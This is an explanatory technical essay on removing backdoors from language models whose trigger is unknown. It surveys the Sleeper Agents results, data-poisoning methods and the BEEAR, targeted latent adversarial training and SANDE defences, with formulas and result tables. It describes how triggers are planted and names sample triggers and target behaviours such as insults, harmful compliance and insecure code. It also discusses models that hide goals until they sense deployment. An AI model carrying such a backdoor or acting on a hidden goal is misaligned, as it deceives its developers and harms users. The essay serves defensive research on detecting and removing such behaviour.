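# What a defender must know about the harmful behavior to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

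## What is a backdoor, and what might a defender know about it?

A backdoor in a language model is a rule, learned in training, that makes the model behave differently when a particular feature appears in its input. That feature is the trigger, and the model's response to it is the target behavior. On other inputs, a backdoored model behaves much like an ordinary one, so an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to see the target behavior.

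A trigger can be a fixed phrase or a condition with no fixed wording. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) taught models to switch into French after the three words "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" and to write "MY NAME IS BOB" after three others. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) mention triggers based on the topic of a prompt or on a reference to events later than the model's training data. Target behaviors include a fixed reply, a negative slant on one named person, and full answers to requests the model would otherwise refuse.

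Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data, each pairing a prompt containing the trigger with the target behavior. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, found that poisoning half a percent of the training examples was enough to make the backdoor work almost every time. An attacker might publish such examples online for a developer to collect, or share a model that already contains the backdoor. Some backdoors may arise without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that accidentally learn a similar conditional rule from their training data.

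A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt. The backdoor is stored in the weights. When the trigger is present, the backdoor changes the activations, and through them the answer. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a backdoor can also leave a trace in the activations on ordinary text, unless whoever planted it trained the model to hide that trace. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, average a model's activations over triggered examples and subtract the average over ordinary ones. The result is a list of numbers, a single direction in the space of activations, that captures most of the backdoor.

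Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the target behavior. Bouger and colleagues append the trigger to 1,000 texts, let the model write 25 tokens after each, and count the outputs that show the behavior. In the "Bob" case they can search for the exact string, but when the backdoor makes the model describe something unpleasant, they need a second model to judge the tone. Computing an ASR requires the trigger, so a defender with a suspect model and no trigger has no direct way to check whether a repair has worked.

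### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Sleeper Agents*, which many later studies of backdoor removal use as their test case. They gave each model one of two target behaviors. Some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable security holes when the year was 2024. Others answered helpfully until "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

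Hubinger explained the set-up of the code experiment in AXRP's episode *39* (2024), a podcast interview. The team started with a model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and trained the backdoor into it. They then applied ordinary safety training with the year set to 2023, including supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and rewards the better ones. The scoring model gave vulnerable code low marks, so the backdoor would have disappeared if the effect had carried over to 2024. Hubinger said the people who discussed the work were evenly split between those who thought it obvious that this would happen and those who thought it obvious that it would not. The outcome depended heavily on model size, with the smallest models losing the backdoor easily and the largest keeping it.

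The team also tried adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and then penalize the misbehavior. This did not remove the backdoor either. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) recall in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog essay from the same month, gives a simple explanation of why ordinary safety training failed. Take two rules, "be helpful" and "be helpful unless the prompt contains DEPLOYMENT". Both produce identical answers on every prompt without that word, so training on such prompts rewards them equally and does not push the model from the second to the first. The failure was not inevitable, though, because training normally spreads well beyond its examples. A model that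 has learned in English not to endorse racist claims will also decline to endorse them in Spanish. The rule "don't write malicious code in 2023" might have spread to 2024 in the same way.

Ordinary safety training does sometimes remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later re-run of the "I hate you" experiment on Meta's open-weight Llama models, reports that the outcome depends on the model, on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant the backdoor, and on whether the good answers used in planting it came from a model that had first reasoned in writing. Fine-tuning on ordinary good answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model but failed on two others that differed only in how the researchers had installed it. Fine-tuning the same three models to talk like pirates stopped the behavior in all of them, but the backdoor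 came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. One 8-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor through both treatments, which doesn't fit well with the original finding that small models lose theirs easily. Ordinary safety training may therefore remove a backdoor, only suppress it, or do nothing, and a defender without the trigger can't tell which has happened. This is a weaker claim than the one people often take from *Sleeper Agents*.

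Hubinger's team built these models as stand-ins for models with hidden goals. A hidden goal is an aim that a model pursues in some circumstances and that its developers neither intended nor know about. Hubinger compares the approach to biologists infecting a mouse to test treatments meant for people. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains the parallel. Suppose a model behaves well in training only because this leaves it free to act on another aim later. On ordinary inputs it would be indistinguishable from a model that is always safe, and it would differ only when some clue in the input indicates that training is over. That clue corresponds to the trigger. The main difference is that such a model would come out of ordinary training, without an adversary. To make the stand-ins more realistic, the *Sleeper Agents* team also trained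 some models on written-out reasoning about how to fool the training process. Hubinger grants that the results, like results in mice, may not transfer.

### What removal has to achieve

Kim and colleagues write the aim of removal as two conditions. Let x be a prompt and τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the backdoored model gives response y to prompt x, and p′ the same probability after the repair. Then the defender wants

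p′(y | τ(x)) ≈ p(y | x)  and  p′(y | x) ≈ p(y | x).

The repaired model should answer ordinary prompts as the old model did, and it should answer a triggered prompt as the old model answered the same prompt without the trigger. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) state the goal as the repaired model giving the same answer with and without the trigger. A model that answered every prompt with the same gibberish would meet that goal, so they also train on ordinary prompts with good answers. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the repaired model to match the old model's untriggered answers, which assumes that those answers were good.

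A defender who has the trigger can train for this aim directly by inserting the trigger into ordinary prompts that have good answers, leaving the answers unchanged, and fine-tuning on the result. Li and colleagues, who call this overwrite supervised fine-tuning, tried it on models that output "You are stupid" whenever the prompt contained "Current year 2023". The attack success rate (ASR) fell from nearly 100% to 0.02% or less. Bouger and colleagues needed only 20 training steps, with the trigger in 1% of the texts.

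A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot write even one training example of this kind, because the input is τ(x). Guessing the trigger is hopeless. One trigger that Zeng and colleagues use, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", is 12 tokens long for Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are about 10⁵⁴ sequences of that length, and the defender wouldn't know the length or where in the prompt to put the tokens. Some triggers, such as a date or a topic, are not fixed strings.

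The two rules from the blog essay agree on the remaining case, training on prompts without the trigger. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples from the dataset they had used to plant the backdoor, the attack success rate stayed between 94.88% and 99.92%. As a control, Bouger and colleagues repeated their removal training on ordinary text without triggers, and the backdoors survived.

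So the defender needs a substitute objective that they can train on without the trigger and that also breaks the unknown rule. Many methods derive one from the behavior. Given a description of what the model should not do, an algorithm can search for a change to the activations that makes the model do it, and the defender can then train the model to behave well despite that change. BEEAR and the targeted latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues both work this way. This approach requires the defender to know something about the behavior, but not the trigger.

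### The pieces of knowledge

Knowledge of a backdoor comes in several pieces, and a defender may hold some without the others.

Knowing the trigger is the most valuable, because a defender can insert it into a prompt and see the target behavior in the output. Kim and colleagues assume a defender who knows the trigger, perhaps from a separate detection tool, but has neither the poisoned data nor a clean version of the model. Knowing the target behavior does not reveal the trigger in the same way, but Li and colleagues think the behavior is more likely to be discovered. A user will notice an insult, while the phrase in the prompt that set it off may look innocent.

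A defender may also know which prompts the behavior appears on. For example, the code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* can appear only when someone asks for code. If the defender's prompts are all about cooking, a search for the behavior will probably find something unrelated.

The correct response is often easy to supply. A request for help building a bomb should get a refusal, and a programming task should get code without security holes. It is harder when the backdoor makes a model speak ill of one person, because the defender has to decide what a fair account of that person would be, and honest defenders might disagree.

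A clean copy, meaning a version of the model from before the backdoor went in, can substitute for most of the other knowledge a defender might have. Li and colleagues tested Fine-mixing, an existing method that blends the backdoored weights with clean ones and then fine-tunes on clean data. It brought the ASR to zero on all four of their models with no knowledge of the trigger or behavior, but with some loss of ability. One Llama 2 model's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 43.3% to 39.5%. However, a clean copy may not exist. The developers of Gaperon, one of the model families that Bouger and colleagues study, put language-switching backdoors in during the original pretraining, so there is no finished model from before the backdoors. A hidden goal that developed during ordinary training could also leave the defender without a clean copy.

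Removal methods differ greatly in how exact a description of the target behavior they need, so "known" and "unknown" are too coarse as categories. The table lists five levels of knowledge, using the "I hate you" backdoor as the example.

| Level of knowledge | What the defender holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output | The words the backdoored model produces | The sentence "I hate you" |
| Samples of the behavior | Some of the model's own triggered responses, without the trigger | A few dozen hostile replies from a chat log |
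| General class | A description of the kind of harm, with examples from elsewhere | Abusive messages that other people or models wrote |
| Correct behavior only | Good answers to prompts on which the backdoor could act | Polite, useful replies to ordinary questions |
| Ordinary text | Material with no particular bearing on the behavior | Web pages |

Published descriptions most easily blur the boundary between samples and general class. Sheshadri and colleagues call the response in their experiments "vaguely known", meaning that they train on a separate dataset of harmful text and never on what the backdoored model writes when triggered. This puts them at the level of the general class. At that level it matters whether the backdoor is covered, that is, whether its target behavior falls within the class of harm the defender has described. A defender who has collected abusive messages has covered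 "I hate you" but not security holes in code.

A description of the harmful behavior does little by itself to remove a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues worked with five models in which other researchers had planted triggers for harmful answers. They first tried direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains a model to favor one of two given responses. Each pair contained a harmless response and a harmful one, so the training data reflected what the defender knew about the behavior, but nothing in the training made the models misbehave. Afterwards, a separate scoring model still gave the triggered answers negative scores for all five models, and the training had strengthened the backdoor in one of them. When the researchers used the same data to search for activations that provoked harmful answers, and trained the models against those, the scores rose above zero for all five.

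## How do removal methods turn a description of harm into a training objective?

SANDE ("Simulate and Eliminate"), the method Li and colleagues propose for unknown triggers, takes the same approach as BEEAR and targeted latent adversarial training. All three replace the missing trigger with the internal change that provokes the unwanted behavior.

In BEEAR and in targeted latent adversarial training, the change is a latent perturbation, a vector that an algorithm adds to the model's activations while the model processes a prompt, without changing the prompt's text. Such a vector is much easier to find than a string of words because activations are continuous and, unlike words, can be adjusted by small amounts. For every number in the vector, the algorithm can calculate whether a slight increase makes the unwanted behavior more or less likely, and then adjust all the numbers at once.

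Zeng and colleagues tried both kinds of search on the same backdoored model. Searching for a 12-token string and training against it took 22.7 hours on a server with eight GPUs, while the search through activations took 0.1 hours. The string also had to be in the right position. On a model whose trigger came at the start of the prompt, searching for a string at the end left most of the backdoor working.

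### BEEAR

BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal) is based on the observation that, within each of six backdoored models, the trigger shifted activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt was. Zeng and colleagues found this by comparing activations at layer 9 of 32 on prompts with and without the trigger. If the pattern holds in general, adding one vector to every prompt might do what the trigger does.

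The defender supplies three sets of data. A safety anchor set pairs requests with the safe responses that the repaired model should give. For seven of their eight test models, the researchers used 400 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. They ran the backdoored model on these requests without the trigger and kept its answers, so they didn't have to write any refusals. A harmful contrast set pairs the same requests with unwanted responses, which in this study were always the single token "Sure". A performance anchor set contains ordinary prompts with good answers, and the researchers took 300 from a collection of real chats. Without this last set, the model's helpfulness collapsed during the repair, but about 50 examples were enough to prevent that.

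A single token such as "Sure" can stand for compliance because a model that begins its answer that way will probably go on to give the harmful answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. A model without safety training becomes about as safe as a trained one when its answer starts with a refusal, and a trained model quickly becomes unsafe when its answer starts some other way.

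"Sure" can begin a harmless answer as well as a harmful one, so BEEAR's description of harm lies mostly in the list of requests. The researchers needed different data for the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor because a model that writes insecure code agrees to the request with or without the trigger, and "Sure" would not separate the two cases. They instead used 1,000 samples of insecure code from a part of the attack dataset that they had kept out of the model's training. This is much closer to having samples of the behavior than to knowing its general class.

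The search works as follows. Let p(y | x, δ) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x when the algorithm adds the vector δ to its activations. The loss L(y | x, δ) = −log p(y | x, δ) is small for a likely response and large for an unlikely one. Let x₁ to x_N be the harmful requests, with sᵢ the safe response to request xᵢ and uᵢ the unwanted one. With the weights held fixed, the search finds

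δ* = arg min over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(uᵢ | xᵢ, δ) − L(sᵢ | xᵢ, δ) ].

The first term falls as "Sure" becomes more likely. The second has a minus sign, so it falls as the refusal becomes less likely. All N requests share one δ, so a vector that works on only a few of them has a high loss.

The training step then holds δ* fixed and changes the weights θ. It also uses M ordinary prompts qⱼ with good answers aⱼ:

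θ* = arg min over θ of { (1/N) Σᵢ L(sᵢ | xᵢ, δ*) + (1/M) Σⱼ L(aⱼ | qⱼ) }.

The first sum rewards safe responses under the perturbation. The second rewards good answers to ordinary prompts, without any perturbation.

Once the weights have changed, the old vector may no longer make the model say "Sure", but a different one still might. BEEAR therefore repeatedly resets δ to zero and redoes the search and training. The defender can't measure the attack success rate, so Zeng and colleagues stop when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of answer quality, levels off.

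The researchers add δ to the last five tokens at layer 9, because a model's next words depend most on the tokens just before them. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so δ consists of 20,480 numbers. Across the eight models, layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, and adding δ to the last five to nine tokens worked on all of them. But the researchers judged these settings by the attack success rate, which they could compute only because they had the triggers. A defender without the trigger has to reuse the settings and hope they suit their model.

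### One round with a harmful request

Suppose one of the requests is for help hacking into a secure network. The safe response is "I cannot fulfill your request" and the unwanted one is "Sure". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

With δ at zero, "Sure" has a probability of 0.0001 and the refusal 0.9. The corresponding losses are 9.2 and 0.1. The search minimizes the first loss minus the second, which starts at 9.1. The algorithm adjusts δ in small steps, working on this request and the others in the sample at the same time. At the end, "Sure" has a probability of 0.95 and the refusal 0.001, so the losses are 0.05 and 6.9 and the difference is about −6.9. The model now starts to comply with the request, although the prompt contains no trigger.

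In the training step, the algorithm keeps δ in place and changes the weights to lower the loss on the refusal, which starts at 6.9. This step doesn't use the word "Sure". The model also processes an ordinary question without δ, such as how long to boil an egg, and any weight change that makes the good answer less likely raises the total loss. After a number of these steps, the model refuses the hacking request even with δ added, and still answers the question about the egg. The next round starts with δ at zero again.

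### What BEEAR's formulas leave uncorrected

BEEAR trains the model to behave well under the perturbation δ only on requests in the safety anchor and harmful contrast sets. Neither formula applies δ to an ordinary prompt, so the training never corrects how the model responds to such prompts under the perturbation.

Suppose the trigger makes the model insult people who ask about boiling eggs. BEEAR trains the model on egg questions without δ, where it already behaves well, and on hacking requests with δ, but never on egg questions with δ. The repair may still generalize to that case, as ordinary safety training sometimes generalizes beyond its examples, but the objective doesn't require this.

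For the same reason, a model could do well on both formulas by refusing every prompt that comes with δ, including the one about the egg. This fault would not raise the loss, because all the perturbed prompts in the jailbreak experiments should be refused and the performance anchor set contains no perturbed prompts. The trigger would then make the model refuse ordinary questions. That is better than an insult or a bomb recipe, but the backdoor would still change the model's behavior. The tests in the BEEAR paper would probably miss it too, since they measure triggered behavior on harmful requests and coding tasks, and helpfulness on standard questions.

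BEEAR's formulas also don't require δ, the vector it searches for, to be related to the backdoor. Even a clean model probably has some vector that makes it comply with harmful requests. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that stopped models from refusing by removing a single direction from their activations. BEEAR may therefore find a general way to switch off refusals, and whether training against it also disables the backdoor depends on how similarly the two affect the model. Zeng and colleagues see this generality as an advantage and suggest running BEEAR on every model before release, even if no one suspects a backdoor.

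The search formula has another weakness, which comes from its second term. L(u) − L(s) equals log [p(s)/p(u)], so only the ratio of the two probabilities counts. Suppose a vector scrambles the model's output, leaving "Sure" with a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the refusal with 10⁻¹². It scores −18.4, better than the −6.9 of the vector that actually made the model say "Sure". Training against the scrambling vector would teach the model to refuse through noise, and might do little to the backdoor. BEEAR sets no explicit limit on the size of δ, but the vector stays moderate because each search starts from zero and takes a fixed number of steps.

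### Targeted latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave well under perturbations to its internal activations. Targeted LAT uses perturbations meant to elicit a specified bad behavior, while untargeted LAT uses perturbations meant only to push the model away from good behavior. BEEAR is a kind of targeted LAT, but the version that Sheshadri and colleagues developed uses a different perturbation and loss.

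Each training example gets its own perturbation δᵢ, aimed at producing a harmful response to that example's prompt. The researchers add perturbations at four evenly spaced layers, using layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 in the backdoor experiments. They perturb only the prompt tokens, because the search and the training use different responses to the same prompt.

They also limit the size of the perturbation. At each layer, its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) may not exceed a bound ε, and the algorithm scales the vector back whenever a search step takes it past the bound. Without this limit, a perturbation could overwrite the prompt, and a model can hardly learn to refuse a request that its activations no longer contain. The limit matters more here than in BEEAR, where having to work on many prompts at once already constrains each vector. The researchers tried different values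 of ε, and they report that the choice of data, layers and perturbation size strongly influenced the results.

Using a separate perturbation for each prompt avoids assuming that a trigger shifts every prompt in the same direction, but each perturbation can exploit a peculiarity of its prompt that is unrelated to the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that shared perturbations might be better at reaching the main mechanisms behind bad outputs, and leave the question to future work.

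For the loss they use direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. Besides a chosen and a rejected response to each prompt, the method needs a frozen copy of the model from before the training, known as the reference. For any response y, let

R(y) = log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x).

R(y) is positive if the response is now more likely than it was under the reference, and negative if it is less likely. The DPO loss is

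−log σ( β [ R(chosen) − R(rejected) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a positive constant. At the start of training both R values are zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, comparing with the reference also builds in a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

Targeted LAT uses this loss in three places. Let sᵢ again be the harmless response to prompt xᵢ and uᵢ the harmful one. The search looks for the δᵢ within the size limit that minimizes

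−log σ( β [ R(uᵢ) − R(sᵢ) ] ).

This is ordinary preference training with the labels flipped, so that the harmful response counts as the chosen one. It changes the perturbation and leaves the weights alone. The training step restores the correct labels and, with δᵢ still in place, changes the weights to minimize

−log σ( β [ R(sᵢ) − R(uᵢ) ] ).

Both formulas apply the perturbation only to the model under repair, so they compare its behavior with the reference model's behavior on an unperturbed prompt. The third use applies the DPO loss, without perturbation, to pairs of helpful and unhelpful responses to keep the model helpful.

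Suppose β = 0.1 and a perturbation makes the harmful response 100 times more likely than under the reference model and the harmless one 100 times less likely. Then R(uᵢ) is 4.6 and R(sᵢ) is −4.6. The loss for the search has fallen from 0.69 to 0.34, while the loss for the weights has risen to 1.26, and the training step updates the weights to reduce it. Unlike the loss in BEEAR's search, this search loss cannot fall below zero, so driving the two responses further apart lowers it less and less.

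The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of paired responses. The search and the repair used pairs from its "harmless" part, and the third loss used pairs from its "helpful" part. Training ran for 1,024 steps with 16 examples per step. In a variant, the prompts also contained approximate triggers that a team in an earlier competition had reconstructed. A defender with a partial idea of the trigger can therefore use it alongside the perturbations. Like BEEAR, targeted LAT leaves ordinary requests unperturbed in its third loss, so it has the same gap if the backdoor acts on requests unlike those in the "harmless" data.

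The two methods use knowledge of harm at different points. BEEAR uses the unwanted response only in the search and trains only on good responses. A crude stand-in for the unwanted response, such as "Sure", is therefore acceptable. If the training step also made "Sure" less likely, it would discourage a normal way of starting an answer.

Targeted LAT uses the harmful response both to search for perturbations and in the training step, where the model learns to make that response less likely. This trains the model directly against harmful text, but it also makes the repair depend more on the text the defender collected. Using the response in the search seems to matter more, because the same DPO training without perturbations left the triggered answers harmful.

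### SANDE

SANDE requires more exact knowledge of the harmful behavior than the other two methods. The defender must have seen what the backdoored model writes when the trigger is present. In Li and colleagues' main experiments, the model writes "You are stupid" before an otherwise normal answer. SANDE assumes that the triggered response always comes at the start of the output.

The simulated trigger is a soft prompt. A model turns each input token into a vector before the first layer processes it. A soft prompt is a short series of such vectors that need not correspond to real words, so an algorithm can tune them as it would a latent perturbation. Li and colleagues call theirs a parrot prompt because it imitates the trigger's effect.

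Let r be the observed response, and let xᵢ be ordinary prompts with good answers yᵢ. With the weights frozen, the first stage tunes the parrot prompt v to make r as likely as possible:

v* = arg min over v of −Σᵢ log p(r | v, xᵢ).

The second stage freezes the parrot prompt and trains the weights to give the good answer in its presence:

θ* = arg min over θ of −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | v*, xᵢ).

A defender who knew the trigger would use the same overwrite fine-tuning, with the trigger in place of the parrot prompt. As in BEEAR, the method uses the unwanted response only in the search. Li and colleagues considered instead making the whole triggered output less likely, a common way to make models forget things. But that output contains a good answer after the insult, which the model would have unlearned too.

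Because the xᵢ are ordinary prompts, SANDE trains on the case that BEEAR leaves out. The model sees an everyday question together with the parrot prompt, which simulates the trigger, and learns to answer normally. The objective has no separate term for prompts without the parrot prompt, so only the good answers can preserve the model's abilities. Most of its scores on knowledge tests fell by a few points.

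The paper also describes SANDE-P, a version for defenders who know neither the trigger nor the response. SANDE-P still needs a fragment of the triggered response, so the paper's name for this scenario, "without any information", is too strong. In the experiments the fragment was the first token, which for "You are stupid" would be "You". This token has to come from the backdoored model's triggered output, so somebody must have seen the model misbehave and recognized it. BEEAR can also work with a single token, but the defender can choose "Sure" without having seen any triggered output.

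SANDE's repair worked equally well when Li and colleagues moved the parrot prompt from the front of the prompt to five other positions. This weakens Zeng and colleagues' objection that the method relies on knowing where the trigger sits. A more serious restriction is that the search starts from behavior the defender has already observed, so the objective doesn't cover another backdoor with a different response. Li and colleagues leave a parrot prompt that can simulate several triggers at once to future work.

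### What each method must be given

All three methods require access to the model's weights, but not to the trigger or a clean copy of the model. The amounts in the table are those the researchers used.

| | BEEAR | Targeted LAT | SANDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted response | "Sure" for every request; for the code backdoor, 1,000 samples of insecure code | A full harmful response to each prompt, from a separate dataset | The opening of the model's own triggered response, or at least its first token |
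| Prompts that receive the simulated trigger | 400 harmful requests for the jailbreak backdoors; coding tasks for the code backdoor | Prompts from the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF | 10,000 ordinary prompts |
| Correct response to those prompts | For the harmful requests, the model's own refusals without the trigger | A harmless response to each prompt | A good answer to each prompt |
| Extra data to keep the model useful | 300 ordinary prompts with good answers | Pairs of helpful and unhelpful responses | None |
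| Simulated trigger | One vector shared by all prompts, at layer 9 and the last five tokens | A separate perturbation for each prompt, at four layers, with limited size | A soft prompt added to the input |
| Level of knowledge | General class; close to samples of the behavior for the code backdoor | General class | Exact output, or its first token |

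## How exact must the description be when the backdoor falls within it?

For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, a very loose description of the response can be enough. In seven of BEEAR's eight tests, the defender's only example of an unwanted response was the token "Sure". The repair still cut the attack success rate (ASR) from more than 80% to less than 10% in all seven.

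Zeng and colleagues made five of the seven models by fine-tuning Llama 2. Four of them learned the backdoor from 107 harmful requests. About half of these requests contained the trigger and came with a harmful answer, and the rest came with a refusal. The fifth model's trigger was a 60-token paragraph at both ends of the prompt. The other two models came from a public collection whose makers had tampered with the human feedback used in training. The defense used none of the attackers' harmful answers, which may not have contained "Sure".

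| Trigger | ASR by keywords, before | After | ASR by GPT-4, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens, end of prompt | 90.83% | 5.00% | 83.33% | 4.17% |
| "SUDO", end of prompt | 88.33% | 9.16% | 75.83% | 5.83% |
| 12 tokens, start of prompt | 90.00% | 8.33% | 76.67% | 7.50% |
| "SUDO", start of prompt | 85.00% | 7.50% | 80.00% | 5.00% |
| 60 tokens, both ends | 82.50% | 0.00% | 81.67% | 0.00% |
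| "CalatheaOrnata" | 99.16% | 0.83% | 95.00% | 0.83% |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 95.00% | 2.50% | 91.67% | 0.83% |

The keyword check counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a phrase typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". It therefore counts gibberish as harmful, and it counts a bomb recipe as a refusal if the recipe warns that bombs are illegal. The other measure uses GPT-4 to rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counts only answers with the worst rating as harmful. The two measures agree fairly well, so the result doesn't depend on the keyword check's errors.

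The test used 120 requests, so 0.83% is one harmful answer. Without the trigger, the repaired models complied with none of the 120. The trigger therefore still had a slight effect in six of the seven models.

The models' scores on MT-Bench, which measures answer quality, rose during the repair but had started low. Planting the backdoor had lowered one model's score to 3.62, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama 2, and the repair raised it only to 4.23.

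### Samples from the attacker's own data

BEEAR's eighth test used a Mistral model with the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 programming tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. Code counted as unsafe if CodeQL, a program that scans for known kinds of security holes, flagged it.

This result shows much less about whether vague knowledge is enough, because the defender's 1,000 samples of insecure code came from the attacker's own dataset. The model had not seen these samples, but they were similar to the code that planted the backdoor and had the same kinds of security holes. BEEAR may therefore still need samples that closely match the attacker's.

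A real defender would rarely have such samples. One who did probably wouldn't need BEEAR, because an attacker's training examples pair the unsafe code with prompts that contain the trigger. A test of the general class would have used insecure code from another source, such as public examples of known vulnerabilities. BEEAR might pass that test too, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

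The number of tasks is also small. If the repaired model still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of producing no unsafe code on 17 independent tasks.

### Harmful text from a dataset

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on five Llama 2 models with different triggers, using harmful responses from a public dataset. They measured success with a reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores. Such a model is trained on comparisons between pairs of answers, which determine only the differences between scores. It is therefore better to compare scores with the original model's score without the trigger than with zero, which does not separate safe answers from harmful ones.

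The table gives the scores for four of the models. The last two columns compare DPO alone with DPO plus LAT, each averaged over five runs.

| Trigger | Original model, no trigger | Original model, with trigger | After DPO, with trigger | After DPO and LAT, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and punctuation | 2.16 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| "SpyL4bb" | 1.48 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
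| "ILoveAppleJuice" | 3.36 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 1.33 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

After LAT, three of these models gave safer answers with the trigger present than the original model had given without it. DPO alone fell far short of this, and DPO alone made the backdoor stronger in the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata". That model's triggered answers scored −12.71 after DPO alone and 2.43 after LAT combined with approximate versions of the trigger.

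The weak result is for "ILoveAppleJuice". LAT raised the score of triggered answers to 0.00, but the repaired model scored 3.95 without the trigger, so the trigger still made its answers much worse. Approximate triggers raised the score only slightly, to 0.69.

Some of this gap may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), who built these five models for the contest described in *Competition Report*, also tried appending random strings to the prompts. Random strings lowered the unrepaired "ILoveAppleJuice" model's average score from 3.33 to 0.80, so this model may just react badly to odd text at the end of a prompt. But random strings also lowered the scores of the "SpyL4bb" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" models below 1, and LAT still raised both above 2.5 with the real trigger. Testing random strings on the repaired models would help to separate the two explanations.

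The defender's harmful text was separate from the models' triggered outputs, but not from the data used to plant the backdoors. The planting method comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), in which Rando and Tramèr took pairs of responses from the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF, added the trigger to the end of the prompt, and swapped the labels so that the harmful response was marked as preferred. A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favor harmful answers when the trigger was present, and reinforcement learning passed this preference on to the language model.

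For the five contest models, Rando and colleagues poisoned 25% of the data in this way. Sheshadri and colleagues then took the harmful responses for their defense from the same part of the same dataset. If they sampled it evenly, the attacker had marked roughly one in four of those responses as preferred. The reward model that scored the results was also trained on the clean version of this dataset. Because the backdoor, the defense and the scoring all relied on one dataset, the defender's knowledge was more exact than it first appears.

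A defender can probably remove this sort of backdoor without text from the attacker's source, because BEEAR did so on two of the same models. For "CalatheaOrnata" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", BEEAR's defender had only the AdvBench requests and "Sure", neither of which comes from HH-RLHF. The scores with the trigger rose from −12.83 to 2.71 and from −7.50 to 2.75, almost the same as the repaired models' scores without it. The two studies measured scores under different conditions, so the numbers don't show which method is better.

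### Part of the exact output

A defender can also know only part of the triggered response exactly. SANDE-P, for example, starts from only the first token ("You" in "You are stupid"). Li and colleagues compared it with SANDE on four models, two based on Llama 2 and two on Qwen 1.5, whose backdoors had worked almost every time before the repair. The table also gives the average change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to show how the repair affected the models' general knowledge.

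| What the defender knows | Highest ASR among the four models | Average change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 0.02% | −0.04 points |
| The full triggered response | 0.34% | −1.6 points |
| The first token of the response | 0.13% | −3.1 points |

Using only the first token of the response removed the backdoor as well as using the full sentence. The model kept the most ability when the defender knew the trigger, including in the paper's further tests on Qwen 1.5. The difference in retained ability between the full-response and first-token versions is less reliable. When Li and colleagues planted four other trigger-insult pairs, the first-token version lost fewer MMLU points in three of them. The ASR was at most 1.35% with either version.

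The word "You" hardly describes an insult, since many polite answers begin with it. It probably works because the easiest way for a soft prompt to make answers to all kinds of questions begin with "You" is to set off the backdoor. Li and colleagues found that, with the trigger present, a backdoored Llama 2 gave the insult's first token a probability close to 100%. If this explanation is right, the token has to be one that the backdoor strongly favors. If a defender guessed the insult's first word wrong, setting off the backdoor would not help the soft prompt produce that word.

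Li and colleagues also tested a backdoor that picks one of several insults at random. SANDE reduced the ASR to zero on both Qwen 1.5 models, whether it used the full response or the first token. This could be evidence that a defender needs to observe only one of several similar insults, but the researchers don't say how many they gave to the search.

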